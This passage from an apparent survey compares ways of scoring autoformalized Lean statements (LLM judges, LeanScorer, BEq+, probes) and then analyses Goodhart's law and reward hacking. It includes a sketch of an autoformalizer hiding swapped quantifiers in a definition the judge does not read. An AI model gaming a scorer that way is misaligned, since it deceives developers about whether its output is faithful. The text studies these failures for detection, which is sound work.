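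$$V_{\text{align}} = \tfrac12\left(V_{\text{cer}} + V_{\text{sim}}\right), \qquad V_{\text{cer}} = \exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)\Big), \qquad V_{\text{sim}} = \cos(u, v).$$

The certainty is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the formal statement, given the source and the preceding tokens. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of the model's internal vectors, one from the end of the source and one from the end of the formal statement. Training pushes these vectors together for matching pairs and apart for mismatched ones. A pair passes if its score is above 0.7.

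Their main example is a puzzle about invented units. Seven ligs equal four lags, nine lags equal twenty lugs, and the task is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. With `a`, `b` and `c` for the values of a lig, a lag and a lug, the conclusion should be `63 * a = 80 * c`. The translation ended in `80 * c = 63`. It compiled and had a BLEU score of 0.90. The alignment model gave it a similarity of 0.94 but a certainty of only 0.25, so the average was 0.59 and the pair failed. (A prover could have caught this one too, because the statement is false for most values of `c`.)

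Averaging makes small errors in long statements hard to detect. Suppose a statement has 60 tokens, and the model gives 59 of them a probability of 0.9 and the one wrong token 0.01. The certainty falls from 0.90 to about 0.83, which lowers the final score by about 0.03.

Lu and colleagues tested the model on correct pairs, each with 21 altered versions. On data resembling its training set, it had a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 86.4%. On miniF2F's test problems, these fell to 66.7% and 63.4%. Since only one pair in 22 was correct, the lower precision still implies that only about 1.5% of the altered versions passed. The larger problem on miniF2F is that the model rejected more than a third of the correct translations.

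The altered versions also cover only a narrow range of possible errors. A program made them by changing constants, exponents, variable types or equality signs, adding a variable, or substituting another problem's statement. None of these edits targets extra hypotheses or swapped quantifiers. Adding an unused real variable doesn't change what a theorem claims, so some of the "misaligned" examples were faithful. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) left FormalAlign out of its comparison because there was no official implementation and the team's own version did not reproduce the reported results.

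### Back-translation and language-model judges

General-purpose language models can read both statements without special training. Yu, Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of using such a model on translations of problems from China's college entrance exam, judging each against human labels.

The first, a single judge, had 100% recall and 73% precision, so it passed every faithful translation, but 27% of what it passed was unfaithful.

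Back-translation uses a model to turn the formal statement back into ordinary language, then compares the result with the original text. Precision was 93%, but recall was only 50%, because correct translations often come back in different words. The method can also miss errors caused by library conventions. A model will naturally translate `A⁻¹` as "the inverse of A", which matches the source even when the Lean statement is wrong because the library defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0.

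The third method, LeanScorer, has stages. One model call splits the source into its conditions and conclusions. Another compares each part with the Lean code, checks for missing conditions, and rates each item A for a perfect match, B for a minor inconsistency or C for a major one. A Sugeno integral, a formula from the theory of decisions with several criteria, combines the ratings:

$$S = \max_i\,\min\big(v_i,\ \mu(A_i)\big).$$

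The ratings are sorted from worst to best, with values $v_i$ of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The set $A_i$ contains item $i$ and everything after it. Its weight $\mu(A_i)$ is the number of A ratings in $A_i$ divided by the total number of items, with a deduction if $A_i$ contains any B. For the ratings B, A, A, A, the full set gives $\min(0.5, 0.675) = 0.5$ and the three As give $\min(1, 0.75) = 0.75$, so the score is the larger of the two, 0.75. A translation with even one C is supposed to be rejected outright.

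With these values and no items rated C, the integral equals the share of items rated A. The pass mark in the experiment was 0.6, so a statement with four items can contain one minor inconsistency and still pass, while one with ten can contain three. Minor inconsistencies include omitted function domains, which can matter a good deal.

LeanScorer reached 94% precision and 89% recall on the exam problems, but Yu, Zhong and colleagues found that it occasionally passed translations ending in `: True`. In these, the autoformalizer had put both the conditions and the conclusions of the source into the hypotheses, leaving nothing to prove. An item-by-item comparison could still find them all in the Lean code.

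A later test found that LeanScorer was much worse at rejecting subtle errors than the errors autoformalizers happened to make. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, ran it with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It accepted 5.1% of 2,236 pairs with autoformalizer errors, which came from an existing benchmark and had been labelled inequivalent by human annotators. They then made 50 pairs with one small change of meaning each, such as restricting a theorem about groups to commutative groups, and LeanScorer accepted 42% of them.

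### Two judges and three human audits

Zhang and colleagues pass a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The second judge changes few results. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

Three reviewers who could not see the judges' grades scored translations by Aristotle, a commercial Lean system. The two-judge rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of 59 cases (91.5%), while LeanScorer, running on an older model, agreed on 45 (76.3%). Most of the difference comes from false rejections, because LeanScorer rejected 11 faithful translations and the two-judge rule rejected 3.

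The comparison provides much less evidence about false acceptances, because the majority of reviewers judged only 6 of Aristotle's compiling translations unfaithful. Having so few unfaithful translations is also largely why the agreement is high. The pair accepted 2 of the 6, and LeanScorer accepted 3. Accepting 2 out of 6 is compatible with a false acceptance rate anywhere from about 10% to 70%, and the reviewers disagreed about one of those 2, the injective homomorphism.

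Two further audits give a better estimate of the judges' error rates. Both cover an agent that Zhang and colleagues built from GPT-5.2 and several tools. The agent produced compiling translations for 198 of the 227 textbook statements, of which the judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. Reviewers read all 67 rejected translations and found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert read a sample of 70 accepted ones and found 3 unfaithful, which suggests about 6 among all 131. The judges therefore accepted roughly 6 of 60 unfaithful translations and rejected 13 of about 138 faithful ones, so both error rates are near 9%.

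With the rule in hand, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between compile rate and acceptance rate for eight systems, in percentage points of the statements each system received:

| System | Gap | Confirmed translation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| StepFun | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Herald | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 14.5 | 14.1 |
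| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The last column is based on human review for the agent and on review by two newer models for the rest. The models' review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues checked it against human labels.

A system can have the largest gap without being the least faithful. The agent has the largest gap, but 87.2% of its statements compiled, and the judges accepted about two-thirds of those. The judges accepted at most 40% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's compiled statements, and its gap is smaller only because fewer of its statements compiled.

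The gap also becomes harder to interpret as systems improve. The share of rejections that are real translation errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of compiling statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. This would explain why so few of the judge's rejections of formalizations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 turned out to be translation errors.

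### Judges on graduate-level mathematics

Judges do worse on harder material. *MathAtlas* contains about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. Patel and colleagues hand-labelled 200 translations from it that compiled, then tested several judges on them. The larger of two CriticLean models, which are trained specifically for this task, was 83% and 86% accurate on two easier benchmarks. On the graduate material, its accuracy fell to 80% for definitions and 75% for theorem statements. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 56% for theorem statements, which is close to guessing if the labels were balanced.

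GPT-5.2 did best, with 86% on definitions and 80% on statements, but its prompt included examples taken from MathAtlas. Patel and colleagues chose the larger CriticLean model for their main experiments because it is cheaper and open. According to that judge, the best autoformalizer they tested got 9.8% of statements right. This figure is rough because the judge is wrong on a quarter of its labelled statements, but its mistakes would have to be heavily skewed toward rejecting correct formalizations for the true result to be good.

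In *ShadowBench*, Han and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each vote three times on whether a translation was faithful, and took the majority of the nine votes. This panel had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 88.9% on undergraduate problems. On advanced problems, its precision was 23.5% and its recall 9.3%, so it accepted about 17 of the 242 outputs, and only 4 of those were faithful. It agreed with the experts on 78.5% of the advanced outputs, less than the 82.2% that a rule rejecting every output would have achieved.

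These problems often need auxiliary definitions and have several conclusions, so the same collapse is unlikely on a single-sentence theorem. But agreement with experts is a poor summary when most translations are wrong.

### Equivalence with a reference, within limits

A proof of equivalence is harder to dispute than a judge's opinion. If a trusted reference translation exists, a program can try to prove that the candidate and the reference imply each other. The check limits which proofs are allowed so that unrelated theorems don't pass.

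Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, start from definitional equality, which holds when Lean can reduce two expressions to the same form by computing and unfolding definitions. This is too strict for the purpose. For a natural number `n`, it identifies `n + 0` with `n`, but not `0 + n` with `n`. Their test, BEq, allows a little more:

1. State the reference as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof.
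2. Try to prove the candidate from it, first with `exact?`, a tactic that searches for a single library result or hypothesis that closes the goal.
3. If that fails, let a language model make several attempts with a short list of eleven basic tactics.
4. Check that the proof uses the reference.
5. Repeat with the two statements exchanged, and accept only if both directions succeed.

One example is the theorem that a finite group of even order has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One translation uses the condition `Even (card G)` and the other uses `card G % 2 = 0`. The proof converts one condition into the other and applies the reference, just as a person would to check that the statements match.

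On 200 pairs with expert labels, BEq made no false acceptances and 19 false rejections, for an accuracy of 90.5%. False rejections were much more common on other datasets. *ASSESS* (2025) found that BEq had a precision above 98% on pairs from miniF2F and from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, but a recall of only 46% and 33%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues used BEq to compare translations that both judges had accepted with expert-confirmed translations of the same statements. BEq established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, and for only about half of the pairs whose two translations were written differently.

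BEq+, a variant from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), replaces the language model with a fixed series of tactics and runs without a GPU. *DRIFT* (2025) evaluates autoformalizers with BEq+ and justifies the choice by citing a reported correlation of 0.974 with human judgments. That correlation doesn't rule out frequent errors on individual statements, because a metric that rejected 40% of every system's faithful translations would still rank the systems correctly. *SemantEq* measured a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 61.8% for BEq+ on 1,303 pairs with corrected labels.

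The safeguard against trivial equivalences turned out to be weak. BEq+ looks for the reference's name only in its first `exact?` attempt. In its other strategies the program inserts the name itself, and a strong closing tactic can then prove the goal from the library without needing the reference. The *SemantEq* team built 50 pairs of different statements that are easy to prove, and BEq+ accepted 44:

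| How the second statement differs | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|
| One extra claim | 18 of 18 |
| A related theorem about the same objects | 9 of 14 |
| An unrelated true fact | 13 of 14 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | 4 of 4 |

BEq+'s developers had found related failures and made a fix the default. Even so, Yu, Wu and colleagues got a similar result from 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, such as $n \cdot 1 = n$ for numbers and $s = s$ for strings. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs as equivalent, depending on the proof search.

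BEq+ in its original configuration accepted 2 of the 2,236 ordinary inequivalent pairs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as an additional prover, it accepted 16, which is still under 1%. For a false acceptance, the search must prove both statements outright, or at least find proofs that don't essentially depend on the assumed statement. Hard theorems prevent this for now, but fewer theorems are hard for a stronger prover. A stronger prover also finds more of the true equivalences, so recall rises along with false acceptances.

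Even with a perfect proof search, BEq and BEq+ would pass a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference, because they measure agreement with the reference.

### Probing the consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh's method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, is meant to provide the benefit of proofs without requiring a reference. A language model reads the informal statement and writes probes, which are smaller claims with a predicted logical relation to it. Some probes should follow from the statement, and others should not be enough to prove it.

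To aim the probes at a particular kind of error, a program makes an altered copy of the source, for example by swapping two quantifiers, and the model looks for claims that separate the original from the copy. An autoformalizer then translates the probes into Lean. For each probe $P$ and candidate $F$, a prover spends up to 30 seconds on $F \to P$ or $P \to F$. The score is

$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of probes with an unexpected result}}{\text{total weight of all probes}}.$$

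A candidate passes at 0.93 or above, goes to a person between 0.78 and 0.93, and fails below that.

On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs that Mohammad and Sheikh built themselves, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and rejected 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3%, and compilation alone caught 41.2%. The compilation figure is odd because these errors are supposed to leave a statement well formed. If 41.2% of the unfaithful statements did not compile, the method's detection rate on those that did could be as low as 82%.

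The probability that a random probe exposes an error ranged from 0.62 for altered quantifiers to 0.31 for altered types. If probes failed independently, all twelve would miss an altered type about 1% of the time. The overall miss rate of 10.4% suggests that the probes for one statement tend to fail together, perhaps because one misreading of the source affects them all.

The method also has the same weakness as provable equivalence. When the source is true, any probe that follows from it is a theorem, so every formalization implies the probe and none can be refuted by it. For example, one natural probe for the extreme value theorem is the claim that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set is bounded above. Even the trivial version with swapped quantifiers implies this claim.

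The evidence has to come from claims that should not be enough to prove the theorem. For example, `0 = 0` should not be enough to prove the extreme value theorem, but a prover can easily derive the swapped version from it, which reveals the error. A stronger prover could also derive the faithful version from `0 = 0` by proving the theorem from scratch, which would raise a false alarm. So the method works only when the wrong statement is easy for the prover to prove and the right one is still hard.

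Han and colleagues apply a related idea to a reference theorem. Before any evaluation, they split the theorem into smaller theorems that together are equivalent to it, and they write the Lean proofs that connect them. A candidate must imply each smaller theorem and follow from all of them together. On the 242 *ShadowBench* outputs, this test had a precision of 100% and a recall of 93%. Preparing it takes about ten minutes per problem, mostly model time with expert review, so it is more practical for a benchmark than for a million training problems.

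### Which score detects which error

The table below applies to statements that compile. It combines the measurements above with what each procedure can detect in principle. "Some" means the score catches some cases and misses others. "If hard" means BEq and BEq+ catch the error reliably only when their search cannot prove the reference outright. "Untested" means the published tests of FormalAlign did not target that kind of error.

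Formalization scores are best at catching false statements, since a proof requirement excludes them, and worst at catching true statements that claim too little. Such weak statements compile and have proofs, and the remaining checks either depend on a judge's attention or need a reference that is hard to prove. Selection and training therefore have the most room to use weak statements to raise a score without making the translations more faithful.

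| Kind of unfaithful statement | Compiles | Has a proof | BLEU | FormalAlign | Back-translation | Judges | BEq, BEq+ | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: missing hypothesis or wrong formula | No | Yes | No | Some | Some | Some | Yes | Some |
| False: library convention | No | Yes | No | Untested | No | Some | Yes | Some |
| Weakened: extra hypothesis or weaker conclusion | No | No | No | Untested | Some | Some | If hard | Some |
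| Trivial: swapped quantifiers | No | No | No | Untested | Some | Some | If hard | Some |
| Trivial: library convention | No | No | No | Untested | No | Some | If hard | Some |
| Vacuous: contradictory hypotheses | No | No | No | Untested | Some | Some | If hard | Some |
| Unrelated theorem | No | No | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | If hard | Some |

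## How a score and its target come apart, in formalization and elsewhere in machine learning

Suppose one translation in a hundred is a weakened statement that the judge accepts. If a developer uses the judge only to measure an autoformalizer, the measurement is off by about one percentage point. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when the developer also keeps or rewards the translations that pass. Both practices change the mix of translations, so the error can grow far beyond one percentage point.

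In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a quantity that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). Charles Goodhart made the point in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published and lists as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In Goodhart's version, a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the auditing of British universities.

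Neither version explains why the relationship breaks or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but respond to different remedies, and a formalization score can suffer from all four.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

No score is exact. A translation can score well because it is good or because the score happened to err in its favour, and choosing the highest score favours both. For a simple model, let $M$ for the moment be a graded mark, the average that careful experts would give a translation out of 10, and let

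$$S = M + Z,$$

where $Z$ is noise with mean zero that does not depend on $M$. If both are normally distributed and $\mu$ is the average mark, a translation with score $s$ has an expected true mark of

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid S = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version.

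Suppose the true marks have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1. The fraction is then one half, so half of any lead over the average is luck. The best-scoring of 8 translations has an expected score of 7.01 and an expected true mark of 6.01. With 100 translations, the figures are 8.55 and 6.77. The gap between the two grows from about 1.0 to about 1.8. In this model, choosing from more candidates still always raises the expected true mark, though by less than it raises the expected score.

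Pass-or-fail verdicts can be noisy in the same way. Suppose all eight of an autoformalizer's translations of the square-root inequality add the hypothesis `a = b`, so none should pass, and the judge fails to detect the addition in one reading out of five, at random. Goedel-Prover's rule requires at least two favourable verdicts out of four, so each translation passes with probability 0.18. The chance that at least one of the eight passes is 0.80.

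Four fresh verdicts on that translation would reject it 82% of the time. Scoring the winners again is therefore a good test for regressional error, because a translation that won by luck will usually score lower the second time, while one with an error the scorer consistently misses will score well again.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the score worked

Selection can also reach outputs unlike any on which the developer checked the score. Sometimes the score was only ever an approximation that held for ordinary outputs. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point $a$, which Manheim and Garrabrant write, in the present notation, as

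$$M = \begin{cases} S + b & \text{if } S \le a,\\ S + c & \text{if } S > a.\end{cases}$$

If $c$ is far below $b$, crossing $a$ raises the score and lowers the true mark. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation. It describes extremal error as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

For an example in Lean, imagine a developer who notices that bad translations tend to lack hypotheses, and who therefore awards one point for each hypothesis present. These are five translations of the square-root inequality, all of which compile:

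| Hypotheses | Score | What the statement is |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | False: take a = b = −1 |
| `0 ≤ a` | 1 | False: take a = 0, b = −1 |
| `0 ≤ a`, `0 ≤ b` | 2 | Faithful |
| `0 ≤ a`, `0 ≤ b`, `a = b` | 3 | Weakened |
| `0 ≤ a`, `0 ≤ b`, `a = b`, `a ≠ b` | 4 | Vacuous |

A developer who had only seen translations with up to two hypotheses would find no fault with the score. But a search for the highest score ends at the vacuous statement, which gets a 4 every time it is scored. Here more search makes the result worse, which cannot happen in the regressional model.

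### Causal: raising the score without moving the goal

A score can correlate with faithfulness because something else causes both. Suppose half of an autoformalizer's problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 90% of its translations begin with a comment restating the problem, and 90% are faithful. On hard problems, 10% begin with such a comment, and 30% are faithful. Within each group, comments and faithfulness are unrelated. Overall, however, 84% of the translations with comments are faithful, compared with 36% of those without.

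A developer who keeps only the commented translations gets a better dataset, because a comment is a sign that the problem was easy. If the developer instead tells the autoformalizer to comment on everything, every translation has the feature that used to indicate a good one, but the share of faithful translations is still 60%, because a comment does not change what a Lean statement means. (Writing the comment could help indirectly if it made the model more careful.) If the score comes from a judge that relies on the comment when it should be reading the code, the score rises anyway.

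Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where such an intervention can break the link between goal and score: a shared cause of both, a step between them, and the score itself. Of the uses of a score described earlier, a filter only selects, while a repair loop intervenes by giving the autoformalizer feedback on what to change. The autoformalizer can then remove a compiler error by deleting the hypothesis that caused it.

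### Adversarial: acting on knowledge of the score

The remaining variant involves a second agent with its own goal, which chooses its actions based on how the developer will select. In a small model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the developer's score is $S = M + X$, where $X$ is error with mean zero. The agent has goal $G$ and favours items with high $G \cdot X$. Over all items, that product is uncorrelated with $G$. But the developer then keeps items with high $S$, most of which have positive $X$. Among those, items with high $G \cdot X$ tend to have high $G$, so the developer's selection ends up serving the agent's goal.

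They also describe a "cobra effect", named after the story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The developer changes the agent's goal from $G$ to $G + S$ by rewarding the score, and the agent raises $S$ in a way the developer had not considered. Reinforcement learning on a formalization score has this structure, if the autoformalizer counts as an agent.

For an example, suppose the judge sees each theorem but not the definitions above it, and the autoformalizer can predict this. Asked to translate the extreme value theorem, it writes a definition

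```
def AttainsMax (f : ℝ → ℝ) (K : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

and then a theorem with all the right hypotheses and the conclusion `AttainsMax f K`. The part that the judge reads looks perfect. But the definition swaps the quantifiers, which makes the theorem trivial.

Regressional and extremal failures can arise from search alone. Causal failures require someone to intervene, though not necessarily with any intent to exploit the score. Only the adversarial variant requires a system that models the score. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a trained autoformalizer does this, because trial and error could also produce `AttainsMax`. One attempt might happen to get the order wrong inside a definition, and if the judge misses the error, training makes similar attempts more likely. The developer could test for this by telling the autoformalizer that the judge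 will now read definitions too. If the error is only a habit, it should persist at first, whereas a system that predicts the judge's response should stop making the error at once.

### Which scores are hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy could mislead, whatever the mechanism. For a model $\pi$, let $J_S(\pi)$ be the average score of its outputs and $J_M(\pi)$ the average of the true goal. The score is hackable, relative to a set of possible models, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

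$$J_S(\pi) < J_S(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi').$$

The definition requires only that some change of model would raise the score and lower what the score is meant to measure, whether or not training would actually make that change.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no fixed plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, so the reward is hackable. The first reward also becomes hackable if plans can vary from day to day. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, then scores higher than one that cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, even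 though it cleans fewer rooms. They prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if the score or the goal is constant. For any finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs of score and goal always exist.

This applies to the score that is 1 when a translation compiles and passes the judge. A judge might accept every faithful translation but also accept one unfaithful translation of some problem. An autoformalizer that translates the problem faithfully half the time, and otherwise writes something the judge rejects, then averages 0.5. One that always writes the accepted mistranslation scores 1 and is never faithful. A single mistranslation that the judge accepts is therefore enough to make the score hackable.

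The definition also counts a harmless judge's score as hackable. Suppose a strict judge rejects every unfaithful translation but also rejects some faithful ones. Given two problems, one autoformalizer writes two faithful translations, and the judge rejects both. Another writes one faithful translation, which the judge accepts, and one mistranslation, which the judge rejects. The second autoformalizer scores higher despite being less faithful, so the score is hackable, even though an autoformalizer with a perfect score would be perfectly faithful.

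*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this notion of unhackability too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true goal. Its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy, such as the model before training. A score that correlates with the goal on that policy's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximises the score does worse on the goal than the reference policy. Under this definition, the strict judge is not hackable, provided that it accepts at least one faithful translation of every problem.

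The newer definition doesn't settle the case of the lenient judge, because many different autoformalizers can get the top score when outputs are only marked pass or fail. An autoformalizer gets the top score if all its outputs pass, whether all of its translations are faithful or none are. The result depends on which of these autoformalizers training produces.

### Reward models under pressure

The best measurements of a proxy failing as optimisation against it increases come from reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use these models' scores to train chatbots. Measuring people's real preferences at every stage would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, called the gold score, as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train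 and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways: best-of-$n$, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the optimised model $\pi$ had moved from the initial model $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

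$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is 0 if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

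with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy and on the method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000.

Best-of-$n$ moves slowly along this curve as $n$ grows. Its divergence is 1.2 nats for $n = 8$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning moves much further, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced, but it also needs more divergence for the same effect.

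Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy score and the $\alpha$ term to regressional error, and the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal error. Regressional error with normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, so the decline needs some other cause. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, gave no better gold score at a given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. (They warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.)

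These experiments are four years old and used models from the GPT-3 series, but later results follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the known bias towards long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

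Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the law. With $N$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2N)\}}$$

in the simplest case, where every answer is a candidate for every prompt and true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The reason is that $N$ comparisons involve at most $2N$ answers, and nobody can gain more from them than by picking the best of those answers. The best of many normal values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The practical advice is to let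 the divergence grow with the logarithm of the data, because any more of it risks optimising the proxy's errors.

A formalization judge resembles a reward model in that its verdicts generalise from examples, so good accuracy on ordinary translations is weak evidence of its accuracy on the translations an optimiser will find. The constants don't carry over, because they are specific to particular reward models scoring chat answers. The rule about data applies most directly to judges trained on labelled translations, such as the CriticLean models. A general-purpose model with a prompt has no obvious $N$ to count.

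The experiments also leave out errors in the labels, because the gold model was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that real labels can differ from what people want. Formalization has this problem too. Most reviewers accepted the translation that implicitly assumed absolute convergence, and a judge trained on their verdicts would learn to accept it as well.

### Heavy tails and pass marks

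The harm an imperfect score can do depends on the size of its rare errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which excessive optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

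*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how a score can rise without its target improving in training with a KL penalty. Let the score be $U = V + X$, the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. When the error is heavy-tailed, some models have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from the initial model, yet are no better than the initial model.

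Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that outputs with an error above 1,000 occur once in a billion attempts. If the model instead produces them once in a hundred attempts, and the relative frequencies of all other outputs stay the same, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.15 nats, far less than for best-of-8. If the model instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The true value hardly changes, because nearly all outputs are the same as before. With an exponential tail, where the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, getting the same rise from errors above $t$ requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however large $t$ is.

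If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, a KL penalty does work. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the true value rises without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

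Light-tailed error that is independent of the true value would not produce the decline in the gold score, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true value. They give the example of a score that is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and exact for the rest. If the noise is wide enough, almost all the extreme scores belong to mediocre outputs. A judge could have this property if it were reliable on statements that are plainly right or wrong and erratic on the subtle mistranslations in between.

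Catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen with a bounded score, and the usual formalization reward is 0 or 1. Limiting a reward has a price when the goal itself has a heavy tail: a stock-trading program with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses. Faithfulness is also 0 or 1, so here the limit loses nothing. But a bounded score still allows an ordinary failure, which follows from the exact solution of the training problem. If training maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the best model is

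$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

With a pass-or-fail score, this multiplies the probability of every passing translation of a problem by the same factor, so the ratio of faithful to unfaithful translations among those that pass stays the same for each problem.

It does not stay the same overall. Suppose the initial autoformalizer passes half the time on an easy problem, always with a faithful translation. On a hard problem it passes 1% of the time, always with an unfaithful one. Under the formula, training does the following:

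| | Pass rate, easy problem | Pass rate, hard problem | Faithful share of passing translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 73% | 2.7% | 96% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |

With the weaker penalty, the average score rises from 26% to almost 100%, while the share of all translations that are faithful rises from 25% to 50%. The autoformalizer has improved, but only half of the passing translations are faithful, although the judge's precision before training would suggest 98%. The calculation does not assume that the autoformalizer has information about the judge or that the judge has become worse. The strong penalty prevents most of the loss of precision by limiting how much training changes the autoformalizer, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' observation about stopping early. Actual training differs from the formula because a network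 that learns a trick on one problem may apply it to others.

### Rewards that copying can satisfy

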